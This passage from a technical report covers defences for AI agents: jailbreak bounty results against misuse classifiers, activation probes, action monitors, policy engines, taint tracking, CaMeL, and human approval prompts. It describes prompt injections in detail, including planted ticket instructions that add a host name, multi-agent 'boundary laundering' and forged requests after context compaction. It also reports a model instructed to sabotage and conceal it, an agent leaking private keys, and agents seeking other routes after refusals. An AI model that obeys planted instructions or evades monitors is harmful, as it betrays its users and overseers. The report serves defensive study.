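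The team then paid people to attack each system through a bounty programme with eight forbidden questions. They defined a *high-risk vulnerability* as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in about 226,000 to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours, by the attackers' own account. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

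### Escalation

An operator can reduce computation with a *cascade*, as already described for prompts, in which a small classifier reads every conversation and a larger model rechecks only those it flags. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but does not by itself cause a refusal, so the operator can set that stage's threshold low.

The team's first cascade used a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second stage and a model about a third as large as its first. Roughly 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If running the larger model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage takes 1/3 and the second takes 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total. Together with better engineering, the cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from the engineering, since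 the updated second-stage classifier already used only a third as much compute on its own.

The remaining expense was mostly the small model that read everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, at every one of its layers. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

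*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

Here *ψ*ₜ contains the activations at token *t* from all layers, and training adjusts *W* and *b*. The function *σ*, the same one that input classifiers use, turns the raw score into a probability of harm. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

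### Training the probe

A score at each token brings two difficulties. One is noise, because a single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. During training, the team therefore averaged the raw scores over the last *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σₖ *z*ₜ₋ₖ, for *k* from 0 to *M* − 1.

They call this *logit smoothing*. A logit is the raw score that *σ* turns into a probability. They chose a window of *M* = 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen of these score −4 and one scores 8. On its own, the score of 8 would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of −3.25 gives about 4%. Larger windows did worse in their tests, probably because they also dilute a short harmful passage. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

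The other difficulty comes from the labels, which describe whole exchanges. Take two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability throughout the opening, since half of the conversations that begin this way have the harmful label. The probe ought to give the opening a low score and wait. The team got this behaviour by weighting the loss at each token:

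*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*).

The formula for *w*ₜ is a *softmax*, which produces weights that add up to 1 and gives most of the weight to the highest scores. The parameter *τ* controls how concentrated the weights are. A small *τ* puts nearly all the weight on the single highest score, while a very large one weights all tokens almost equally. The team used *τ* = 1.

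Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.06, because nearly all the weight falls on the third position, which the probe scores correctly. The unweighted average loss would be 2.7, which would penalize the probe for correctly treating the first two positions as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 for the unweighted average. This heavier penalty is appropriate because, in a system that stops answers mid-stream, one confident false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

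Both changes helped, and the combination worked best. On some 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, about 1.4% got past a probe that used every layer. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier it was meant to replace and almost as well as the retrained Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Its mistakes overlapped less with Haiku's than another external classifier's did, so averaging the probe with Haiku gave better results than either alone. A plausible reason is that the main model has to work out what a disguised request means to answer it, and its activations may record that meaning. Only someone with access to the activations can train such a probe, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot.

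### The production system

The system that Cunningham and colleagues recommend for production runs the probe on all traffic. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a retrained Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score combines the two raw scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

If the probe gives 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −3 (5%), the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. A strong enough score from either one can therefore outweigh the other, but only in escalated exchanges, because the larger classifier never runs on an exchange that the probe scores below the escalation threshold. Setting that threshold low means the probe misses fewer harmful exchanges. The probe escalated about 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refused.

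The new system uses about 0.055 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, about one-eighth of the first cascade's 0.43. The table compares all four systems. The rates and compute figures come from Cunningham and colleagues. This report calculates the 95% intervals from their counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
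|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second stage | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly uses less computation, but the refusal rates need more careful interpretation. Its 0.05% rate comes from a month of *shadow deployment*, in which classifiers score real conversations. The 2025 paper reported 0.38%, but the team's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the newest one. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore came before the probe. At 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 exchanges in a million, and since real attempts to build such weapons are rare, most of those refusals are presumably mistakes.

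### How much safer the newest system is

The lowest vulnerability rate in the table is based on one success in about 198,000 attempts. Because the count is so small, the interval is very wide, from roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, and it overlaps most of the interval for the oldest system. If the oldest and newest systems were equally vulnerable, attackers would still have found at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the newest system about 15% of the time, because it received fewer queries.

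The case for reading the whole exchange is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the one that does not. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this favourable a little under 5% of the time. However, nobody planned this pooled comparison in advance, and the tests also differed in ways other than the classifiers used.

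The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the first cascade guarded Opus 4, and the newest system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in models matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. A newer model may still refuse more by itself, which would inflate the newest system's results. For the last two systems, the team also changed the bounty programme by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the maximum reward to $35,000, and giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably make the newer systems look worse than they are.

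A rate per query is also a flawed measure of security. The threat comes from a few skilled attackers, but the rate falls if a bounty attracts many unskilled participants who send thousands of hopeless prompts. The team excluded accounts whose queries the classifiers seldom refused, since their owners were probably using the free access for something else, but that does not separate experts from beginners. The time taken to find the first vulnerability is a useful second measure. The only one found in the newest system took 30 hours, longer than the first in any of the others.

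Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the first cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could happen to the newest system. All of the authors work at Anthropic. The questions concerned only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the results are good evidence that exchange classifiers make this kind of misuse slow and difficult. They don't show how well the same design would detect a planted instruction in a support ticket, because the training data and the attackers would both be different.

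### Deployed misuse classifiers in September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now both run classifiers like this on their leading models, and they cover more than weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two stages that scan every conversation. A fast classifier, based partly on activations, checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's list of threats, classifies the answer by category and blocks it if the risk is high. Unlike Anthropic's probe, which looks for harmful exchanges from the start, OpenAI's first stage identifies only the subject. This is probably easier, but it means that the second model has to check a lot of legitimate biology.

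For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another set of activation classifiers. When these indicate that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. A false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that they had become stricter with both harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Some of the improvement therefore came from stricter filtering that also blocks legitimate users, although SecureBio's questions are much closer to the boundary between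 harmful and harmless than ordinary traffic is.

Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to get forbidden help from the model and leave it able to do the work. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks for developing software exploits, which the company says it has addressed. Its searchers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which real attackers cannot, so these jailbreaks may have been harder to find from outside.

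Anthropic uses the same biological safeguards for Claude Opus 5.5 as for Fable 5 and 5.1. It describes the model's cyber safeguards as comparably robust to those of Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The biology classifiers cover work in virology, toxicology and molecular design that has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Other classifiers detect requests for help building advanced language models and attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning.

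As with Fable, flagged requests normally go to an older model, which is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and advanced model development, according to Xataka's *Anthropic acaba de lanzar Claude Opus 5.5*. If users turn this switching off, the system blocks flagged requests instead. Sending requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive, because a biologist with an innocent question still gets an answer. Anthropic can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging than it could if every flag meant a refusal. The arrangement works only if the older model cannot give dangerous help or refuses to.

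The number of innocent questions that such classifiers block can change quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August, while continuing to bar virology, toxicology and similar work. If the restrictions on those subjects did not change, most of the earlier blocks must have affected requests that the company never meant to stop.

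### Tool calls that look harmless

All of these filters and classifiers look for something wrong in the text, but an agent can do harm through a tool call whose text has nothing wrong with it. When the company's agent asks for a signature, the call contains a reference to a key and a SHA-256 hash. It fits the schema, includes no secret or link, and has nothing to do with weapons. The hash is 64 characters that look random, and nobody can tell from the hash alone which file it belongs to, so a call to sign the attacker's file looks just like a call to sign the release. Giving an exchange classifier the engineer's prompt may not help, because "tonight's release" does not specify a hash.

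A certificate request is a little easier to check. An exchange classifier might detect that the engineer mentioned one server and the agent listed two host names. But many servers legitimately have several names, and the conversation does not show whether the company owns the second name. That information is in the company's inventory of machines, which the classifier does not have.

Attackers can also spread the innocuous steps that Deng and colleagues describe over several conversations. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine such steps across sessions, accounts and tools. This resembles a reconstruction attack, except that the pieces are in different exchanges, so a classifier that reads one exchange at a time never receives them all.

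Developers have started to monitor actions as well as text, as Anthropic does with its coding agent. OpenAI's new monitor for Astra checks the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation for steps outside the user's instructions, such as unauthorised data transfers, and can pause or end the conversation when it finds a serious one. OpenAI's tests with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, support monitoring actions. When the team told the model to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors that could read its actions detected far more of the sabotage than monitors that could read only its reasoning.

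OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent, whose calls proceed without waiting for a verdict. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour and that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's programming interface, it can send an alert but cannot stop the conversation, because nothing links one request to the next. An engineer can often restore a deleted file after a late alarm, but a signature on a forged release remains valid after the conversation ends. A check on signing must therefore finish before the call runs, and it needs the correct file's hash for comparison.

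## Policy enforcement outside the model

Policy code checks a tool call before the tool runs, so it can prevent a bad signature or certificate from being created. A *decision component* receives a description of the proposed call and returns a verdict. A separate *enforcement component*, placed in front of the tool, then runs the call, refuses it, or escalates it, which usually means holding it until a person responds. This separation lets a company keep its rules in one place and enforce them in front of many tools.

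The description has four parts. The *subject* is whoever is asking, which in the running example is the engineer and the agent session acting for them. The *action* is the operation the tool would perform, and the *resource* is what it acts on. The *context* contains any other facts the rules may use, such as the call's arguments and the number of earlier calls. The enforcement component has to take the engineer's identity and the call count from its own records, because a planted instruction could change anything the model supplies.

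Under *default deny*, the enforcement component refuses every call that no rule permits, including calls to newly installed tools and calls for which the decision component crashed. Rules can limit a call's arguments, such as which accounts it may use or the maximum amount, and set quotas, such as three certificates per session. They can also let the agent inherit the user's permissions, so that each call must fall within both the user's permissions and those the operator gives the agent.

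According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson call default deny for tool calls the most critical design pattern in agent security, and they name two rule engines that can apply it at scale. Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Its rules either permit or forbid a call, a forbidding rule overrides any permitting one, and the result is always yes or no. An operator who wants escalation can query Cedar twice, first to check whether the call may run unattended and then whether it may run with approval. Open Policy Agent evaluates rules written in its own language, Rego, and can return any value, including "ask a person". Neither engine counts earlier calls by itself, so the enforcement component must keep the count and pass it in.

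### A policy for certificate requests

In Cedar, a policy for the company's certificate requests could consist of one rule:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"build-engineers",
  action == Action::"requestCertificate",
  resource == CA::"internal"
) when {
  principal.hosts.containsAll(context.names) &&
  context.lifetimeDays <= 90 &&
  context.issuedThisSession < 3
};
```

The principal is Cedar's word for the subject. The rule permits a request to the internal CA if a build engineer started the session, that engineer administers every host on the list, the certificate lasts at most 90 days, and the session has obtained fewer than three certificates so far. Cedar refuses everything else. (An empty list of names would pass, since it contains no host that the engineer does not administer, so schema validation has to reject it earlier.)

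Suppose the new build server is called build-07. The table shows the result of applying the rule to three requests. The first is what the engineer wanted. In the other two, a message planted in the ticket has led the agent to add a second name.

| | Legitimate request | Outsider's own machine added | Old test machine added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | build-07 | build-07, cdn.example.net | build-07, test-04 |
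| Engineer administers every host | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lifetime of 90 days or less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer than three issued | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Permit | Refuse | Permit |

The rule stops the second request, however persuasive the message is. The third request satisfies every condition. An outsider has broken into test-04, an old test server that the company's inventory still lists under the engineer's name. If an administrator copies the private key to both hosts, the outsider can read it on test-04 and impersonate build-07. Cedar correctly determined that the rule allows this engineer to have such a certificate, but nobody checked whether the engineer wanted it.

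*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines *T*(*q*) as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a user's request *q*, and counts any action outside *T*(*q*) as privilege escalation. A policy permits some larger set *P*, and an attacker can use everything in *P* that is not in *T*(*q*). For example, if an engineer administers 40 hosts and a certificate may cover up to ten of them, the policy permits about 1.2 billion different lists of host names, of which the engineer wanted one. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that *T*(*q*) is often unknown in advance, which is why operators write policies about *P* instead.

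The company could narrow *P*. Allowing only one name per certificate would stop the attack through test-04, but it would also block every legitimate certificate that covers several hosts. Requiring each name to appear in the engineer's own prompt would also stop the attack, but the engineer wrote only "the new build server", so the agent could not obtain the right certificate.

### What agent frameworks check by default

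Developers have to add even a rule as simple as this one themselves. They usually build agents on a *framework*, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the tools. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three frameworks at fixed versions: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. He looked for a check that runs before the tool, examines the argument values, follows fixed rules, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

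LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools an agent can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls *capability gating*, but by default none of them authorises the values in each call. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by the name the model gave and run it with the model's arguments, checking at most their format. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and restricted access keys, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. An account number can be in the right format and belong to an attacker, so a framework that checks only the format makes the agent a confused deputy. Developers can add a check or a human approval step to any of the three frameworks.

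Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain, connected to a simulated payment system, a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call, but his own control, ScopeGate, blocked it. ScopeGate checks that a policy covers the tool, that restricted arguments have values on their approved lists, that any amount is within a ceiling, and that the call has an identifier that prevents it from running twice. It blocks any call that fails a check or causes an error. An operator writes the lists and stores them where the model cannot change them, so that an injection that corrupts a call cannot also extend them.

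ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls that an attacking model produced in 40 rounds of reading ScopeGate's refusals and trying again. It also allowed all ten harmless test calls. The blocked attacks are unsurprising, because no wording can make an attacker's account match the only account on a list. The tests are more useful for finding programming errors, and they found one. An earlier version refused amounts above the ceiling but let through the special software value "not a number", because any greater-than comparison with that value is false. The corrected version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

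The audit covers only three frameworks. It shows what they leave to developers, but does not show that any product built on them is vulnerable. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service and did not examine the software on Stripe's servers. The frameworks' omission matters more if models often propose unauthorised calls. In his companion tests, 12 cheaper models attempted one in 60.3% of cases on average, and 15 leading models in 18.9%. He wrote all the attacks himself, so these rates may not hold for other attacks. The difference is still worrying because companies have good reason to run high-volume agents on cheaper models.

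### Tracking where data came from

A policy can be stricter about values from a stranger's ticket than about values from the engineer, provided that it can tell them apart. This is the purpose of taint tracking. Software attaches a label to each value when it enters the system and computes a new label whenever it combines values. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a policy language with its own enforcement software, use a label with three parts: a sensitivity *s*, a set of categories *C* such as "credentials", and a trust flag *t*. The combination of two labels is

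(*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂).

When two inputs are combined, the result takes the higher sensitivity of the two and the categories of both, and it is trusted only if both inputs are trusted. A list that joins a name from the engineer with a name from an outsider's ticket is therefore untrusted, and a rule can refuse or escalate a certificate request that uses the list.

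The method works well for ordinary programs but poorly for a language model. Once the model has read an untrusted ticket, anything it writes may depend on that ticket. Careful labelling would then mark every later call as untrusted, including legitimate calls.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the design, which extends one Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads emails and documents and extracts values from them, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tags each value with the values it came from. The tags also list who may read each value, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension,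 explains.

In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him of a meeting. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the privileged model never reads the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, a weakness that DeepMind's researchers found in Willison's original design. CaMeL's interpreter tags that address as coming from the email, so a rule can block the reminder or require the user's approval before it is sent.

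Protection against false values is therefore only as good as the rule. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such systems, includes an example modelled on CaMeL. The policy in that example requires a message's subject and body to be trusted but accepts a recipient taken from an untrusted email. An attacker could presumably redirect the message, though they cannot change its content.

CaMeL must plan the steps before it reads any data, which explains why agents using it completed no tasks in AgentDyn. If the engineer asks the agent to deal with a ticket, the privileged model has to plan without any information about whether the ticket is for a certificate, a restart or a new account. It could write a program with a branch for each, but whoever wrote the ticket would then choose which branch runs.

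Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found another limit when several agents work together. They asked an orchestrating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague over Slack. A database agent supplied the records and a notification agent sent the messages, and each agent ran CaMeL. The researchers had planted an instruction in the records to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator handled the records as untrusted data, but then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. Its program therefore included an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

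They call this *boundary laundering*. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested both versions on 949 attack cases for each of five models:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
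| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the average improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks designed for it might succeed. CaMeL has the advantage of protecting the plan even when the model does not recognise an attack. However, the researchers switched off all rules about data, so the results do not cover attacks that only change a value, such as a host name.

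On 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the strongest two. Better models evidently write better programs in advance, so these losses may continue to shrink. *ToolFence* (2026) compared several defences and found CaMeL significantly slower than those that only add a filter or change the prompt, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

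Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, works without planning in advance. It gives each agent, tool and database fixed attributes and records how information moves between them. It then blocks particular paths, permits them or asks the user what to do. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded on two standard benchmarks and that agents completed about as many tasks as without protection. They assume that agents exceed their permissions only when attacked, so these results do not cover unprompted errors.

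### Permissions that earlier calls use up

The quota in the certificate policy makes the verdict depend on what the agent has already done. Such rules can behave unexpectedly, and Agenra is designed for them. In its main example, an agent has to send the public part of a confidential report once to a colleague called Alice. The policy requires the text to come from a tool that removes the confidential fields and the address to come from a particular directory lookup, and it allows at most one attempt. Agenra fixes the lookup before the agent starts, so a supposed new address for Alice in a document has no effect. If the directory later returns a conflicting address, Agenra refuses to send to either address.

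Agenra allows a tool call only if the permission lists for both the user and the application include it, and it deducts the call from both quotas before the tool runs. Failed calls still count because an email server can report an error after delivering a message, and restoring the quota would then allow a second copy.

Widening a permission can break a task. Suppose an agent holds a single-use permission to delete file B, followed by another to delete file A, and deletes A and then B. An administrator widens the first permission to cover either file. Agenra always uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened one and leaves none for B. The agent can also delete A twice, which nobody intended. A better rule for choosing permissions would not always help. With one permission for A or B and another for A or C, the software has to pick one when the agent deletes A, before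 the agent has requested B or C.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker that tries to prove that a revised policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. Of the 51 revisions they wrote, the checker approved all 21 that kept every old sequence and none of the 30 that did not. But it does not check whether the new policy is safe. For example, raising Alice's message quota from one to two keeps every old sequence but also permits a second message.

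The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that the policy's author forgot. The first version of the report policy required the text to be public but did not require it to come from the tool that removes confidential fields, so the agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text. After the team added that rule, an attacker could still have passed other content through the tool until the team added a rule about the tool's input. Both gaps resemble the one in the certificate policy, where every stated condition held.

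In trials with live agents, a standard set of attacks caused the unguarded Qwen model to send the confidential report in 15 of 20 runs and the unguarded Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both to zero, but so did a simpler check that the team wrote by hand for this task. Under attack, Qwen completed the legitimate delivery in only 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10, and adding a guard did not change this.

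### When a summary replaces the user's words

Other systems, such as Progent, have a model write a new policy from each user request to get closer to *T*(*q*). If a user asks how much they spent in March, Progent would permit only reading, so it would refuse the transfer if a transaction record contained an instruction to pay an attacker.

This depends on knowing what the user said, which becomes difficult in long sessions. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the software around it has a model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary, a step called *compaction*. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. In one of their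 tests, the summary listed the blocked transfer to the attacker as unfinished work. Progent treated this as the user's request and wrote a policy that allowed the transfer.

This can happen even when the user has already stated the right account. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), and in 59% of cases when a stronger model wrote the policy. Policies written from the user's own messages never permitted that payment.

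Leading models are good at marking planted instructions in a summary. They did so in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account details. They rarely marked the account number in the notice, because it looked like any other account number. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that judges by text alone. If it accepts genuine records with probability *p*(genuine) and forged ones with probability *p*(forged), then

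*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ TV.

The total variation distance (TV) between the texts of genuine and forged records is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. The same limit applies to input classifiers when an outsider's ticket is worded like a colleague's.

Fei and colleagues therefore keep the user's messages separate from the summary. When each message arrives, their software attaches a cryptographic tag that nobody can forge without a secret key. After compaction, it passes the full list of messages to the policy writer. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the system permits nothing. When the agent worked from the summary, 7 attacks succeeded in 40 attacked sessions without this gate, and none succeeded with it. The agent completed up to 19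 of the 40 legitimate tasks, compared with 27 without compaction, so the summary still made it less capable.

The gate cannot help when the user's request relies on a document for the answer, as in "pay the account in the notice". Systems that take less authority from the conversation are less vulnerable to attacks after compaction. CaMeL, which attaches permissions to values, let 3 of 36 attacks through after compaction. The certificate policy in Cedar would be unaffected, because it uses only the engineer's identity, the inventory, the enforcement component's count and the arguments of the call. OpenAI changed Codex's action reviewer in October 2026 so that it no longer attributes summaries to the user.

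### Asking a person

When rules cannot settle a case, the policy can escalate it to a person. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend escalating every high-impact action, regardless of the software's confidence level. An approver can judge whether anyone wanted the action, but only with the right information.

A prompt such as "Allow the agent to request a certificate?" would be nearly useless for the certificate that includes test-04. The engineer needs to know that the certificate covers a second machine, that the machine's name came from a ticket written outside the company, and that anyone with access to test-04 could then impersonate build-07. Only the first of these facts is in the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new difficulty with agents, in addition to the familiar one that people approve things they do not understand. Taint tracking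 can supply the name's origin, but somebody has to design the prompt to show it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most approval prompts in production consist of a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs an installation script. A user who approves the command authorises everything in the script, but the prompt does not show the script's contents.

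Users also stop reading approval prompts. The same study examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information (some reports fall into both groups). These counts describe how users behave but don't measure how often a tired approver lets an attack through.

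Older research on software permissions supports this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, in which few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. It also cites Böhme and Köpsell, who found in 2010 that people accept dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate without considering them. The rarity of malicious requests makes the problem worse. If one escalated request in 500 is malicious, an approver who automatically says yes will be right 499 times out of 500.

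A long run of approvals is poor evidence that the user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that turns repeated approvals into a permanent permission could therefore do so because the user was tired one afternoon. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them seem to watch the work instead of answering every prompt, which is reasonable if they can undo a mistake, but not when the agent needs approval to sign a release.

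The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. An operator can let rules settle routine cases, or ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. According to the survey of approval designs, screening by risk is the only method claimed to offer both high security and few prompts. The survey found no product using it, although Anthropic's exchange classifier for coding agents has a similar purpose. The prompts that remain should stand out from the routine ones, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could reverse the action.

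The software must then run exactly what the person approved. In Agenra, an approval covers one call with particular values and expires when the agent uses it. If the agent edits the message after approval, it needs a new one. The scope of a refusal should be equally clear, because agents normally look for another route when someone denies a request. An engineer who rejects a certificate for test-04 probably objects to giving test-04 any certificate, but the agent may think the refusal covers only that one request.

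### The cost of complete rules

Rules take work to write and keep current. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's permission system, and he is uneasy about any defence that requires ordinary users to think about policies. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tries to make this easier by letting people without a software background write rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting things, instead of tools. These rules are easier to write, but a person or a program still has to decide which tool calls have those consequences.

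Rules that are too rigid also prevent useful work. When Fei and colleagues fixed Progent's policy at the user's first request, the agent completed a second, different task in only 7 of 60 sessions. When a model wrote a new policy for each request, the agent completed the second task in 41. However, this flexible version is the one that compaction can mislead.

The better choice depends on how varied the agent's work is and how much harm one mistake can do. A coding agent may run thousands of different commands, and nobody could list the acceptable ones in advance. Most of its mistakes are reversible, so a classifier that misses some of them may be good enough. The company's agent obtains certificates and signatures through a few operations that each take a handful of arguments, and a single mistake can do a lot of harm. Complete rules are practical for that agent, as is a commitment check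 for release files that are finished beforehand.

A model can still help with such operations if it can only restrict what the rules allow. An exchange classifier that flags the extra host name could send the request to a person. If the classifier misses the name, the company is no worse off than with the rules alone. However, if the classifier could override a refusal by the rules, an attacker who fooled it would get around the rules as well.

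Rules also depend on the records they check. The certificate rule permitted test-04 because the inventory still listed it, so the easiest fix would have been to remove old machines from the inventory when the company stopped using them.

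## Keys in vaults and hardware modules

Once policy code has allowed a call, the tool usually needs a *credential* to carry it out. For the company's agent, this may be the private key that signs releases or an *access token*, a secret string that a service such as GitHub accepts as proof of who is calling. If an attacker takes over the agent, where the company keeps the credential determines whether the attacker can copy it and use it anywhere until someone revokes it, or can use it only through the company's own systems.

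### Four places for a credential

The simplest place to keep a key is a file or an *environment variable*, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Sambrook and Sovio point out that any tool the agent can call has the same right to read these as the agent, so a planted instruction can make the agent read the key and send it away. They cite a case from early 2026 in which instructions in an email made OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, leak private keys in under five minutes.

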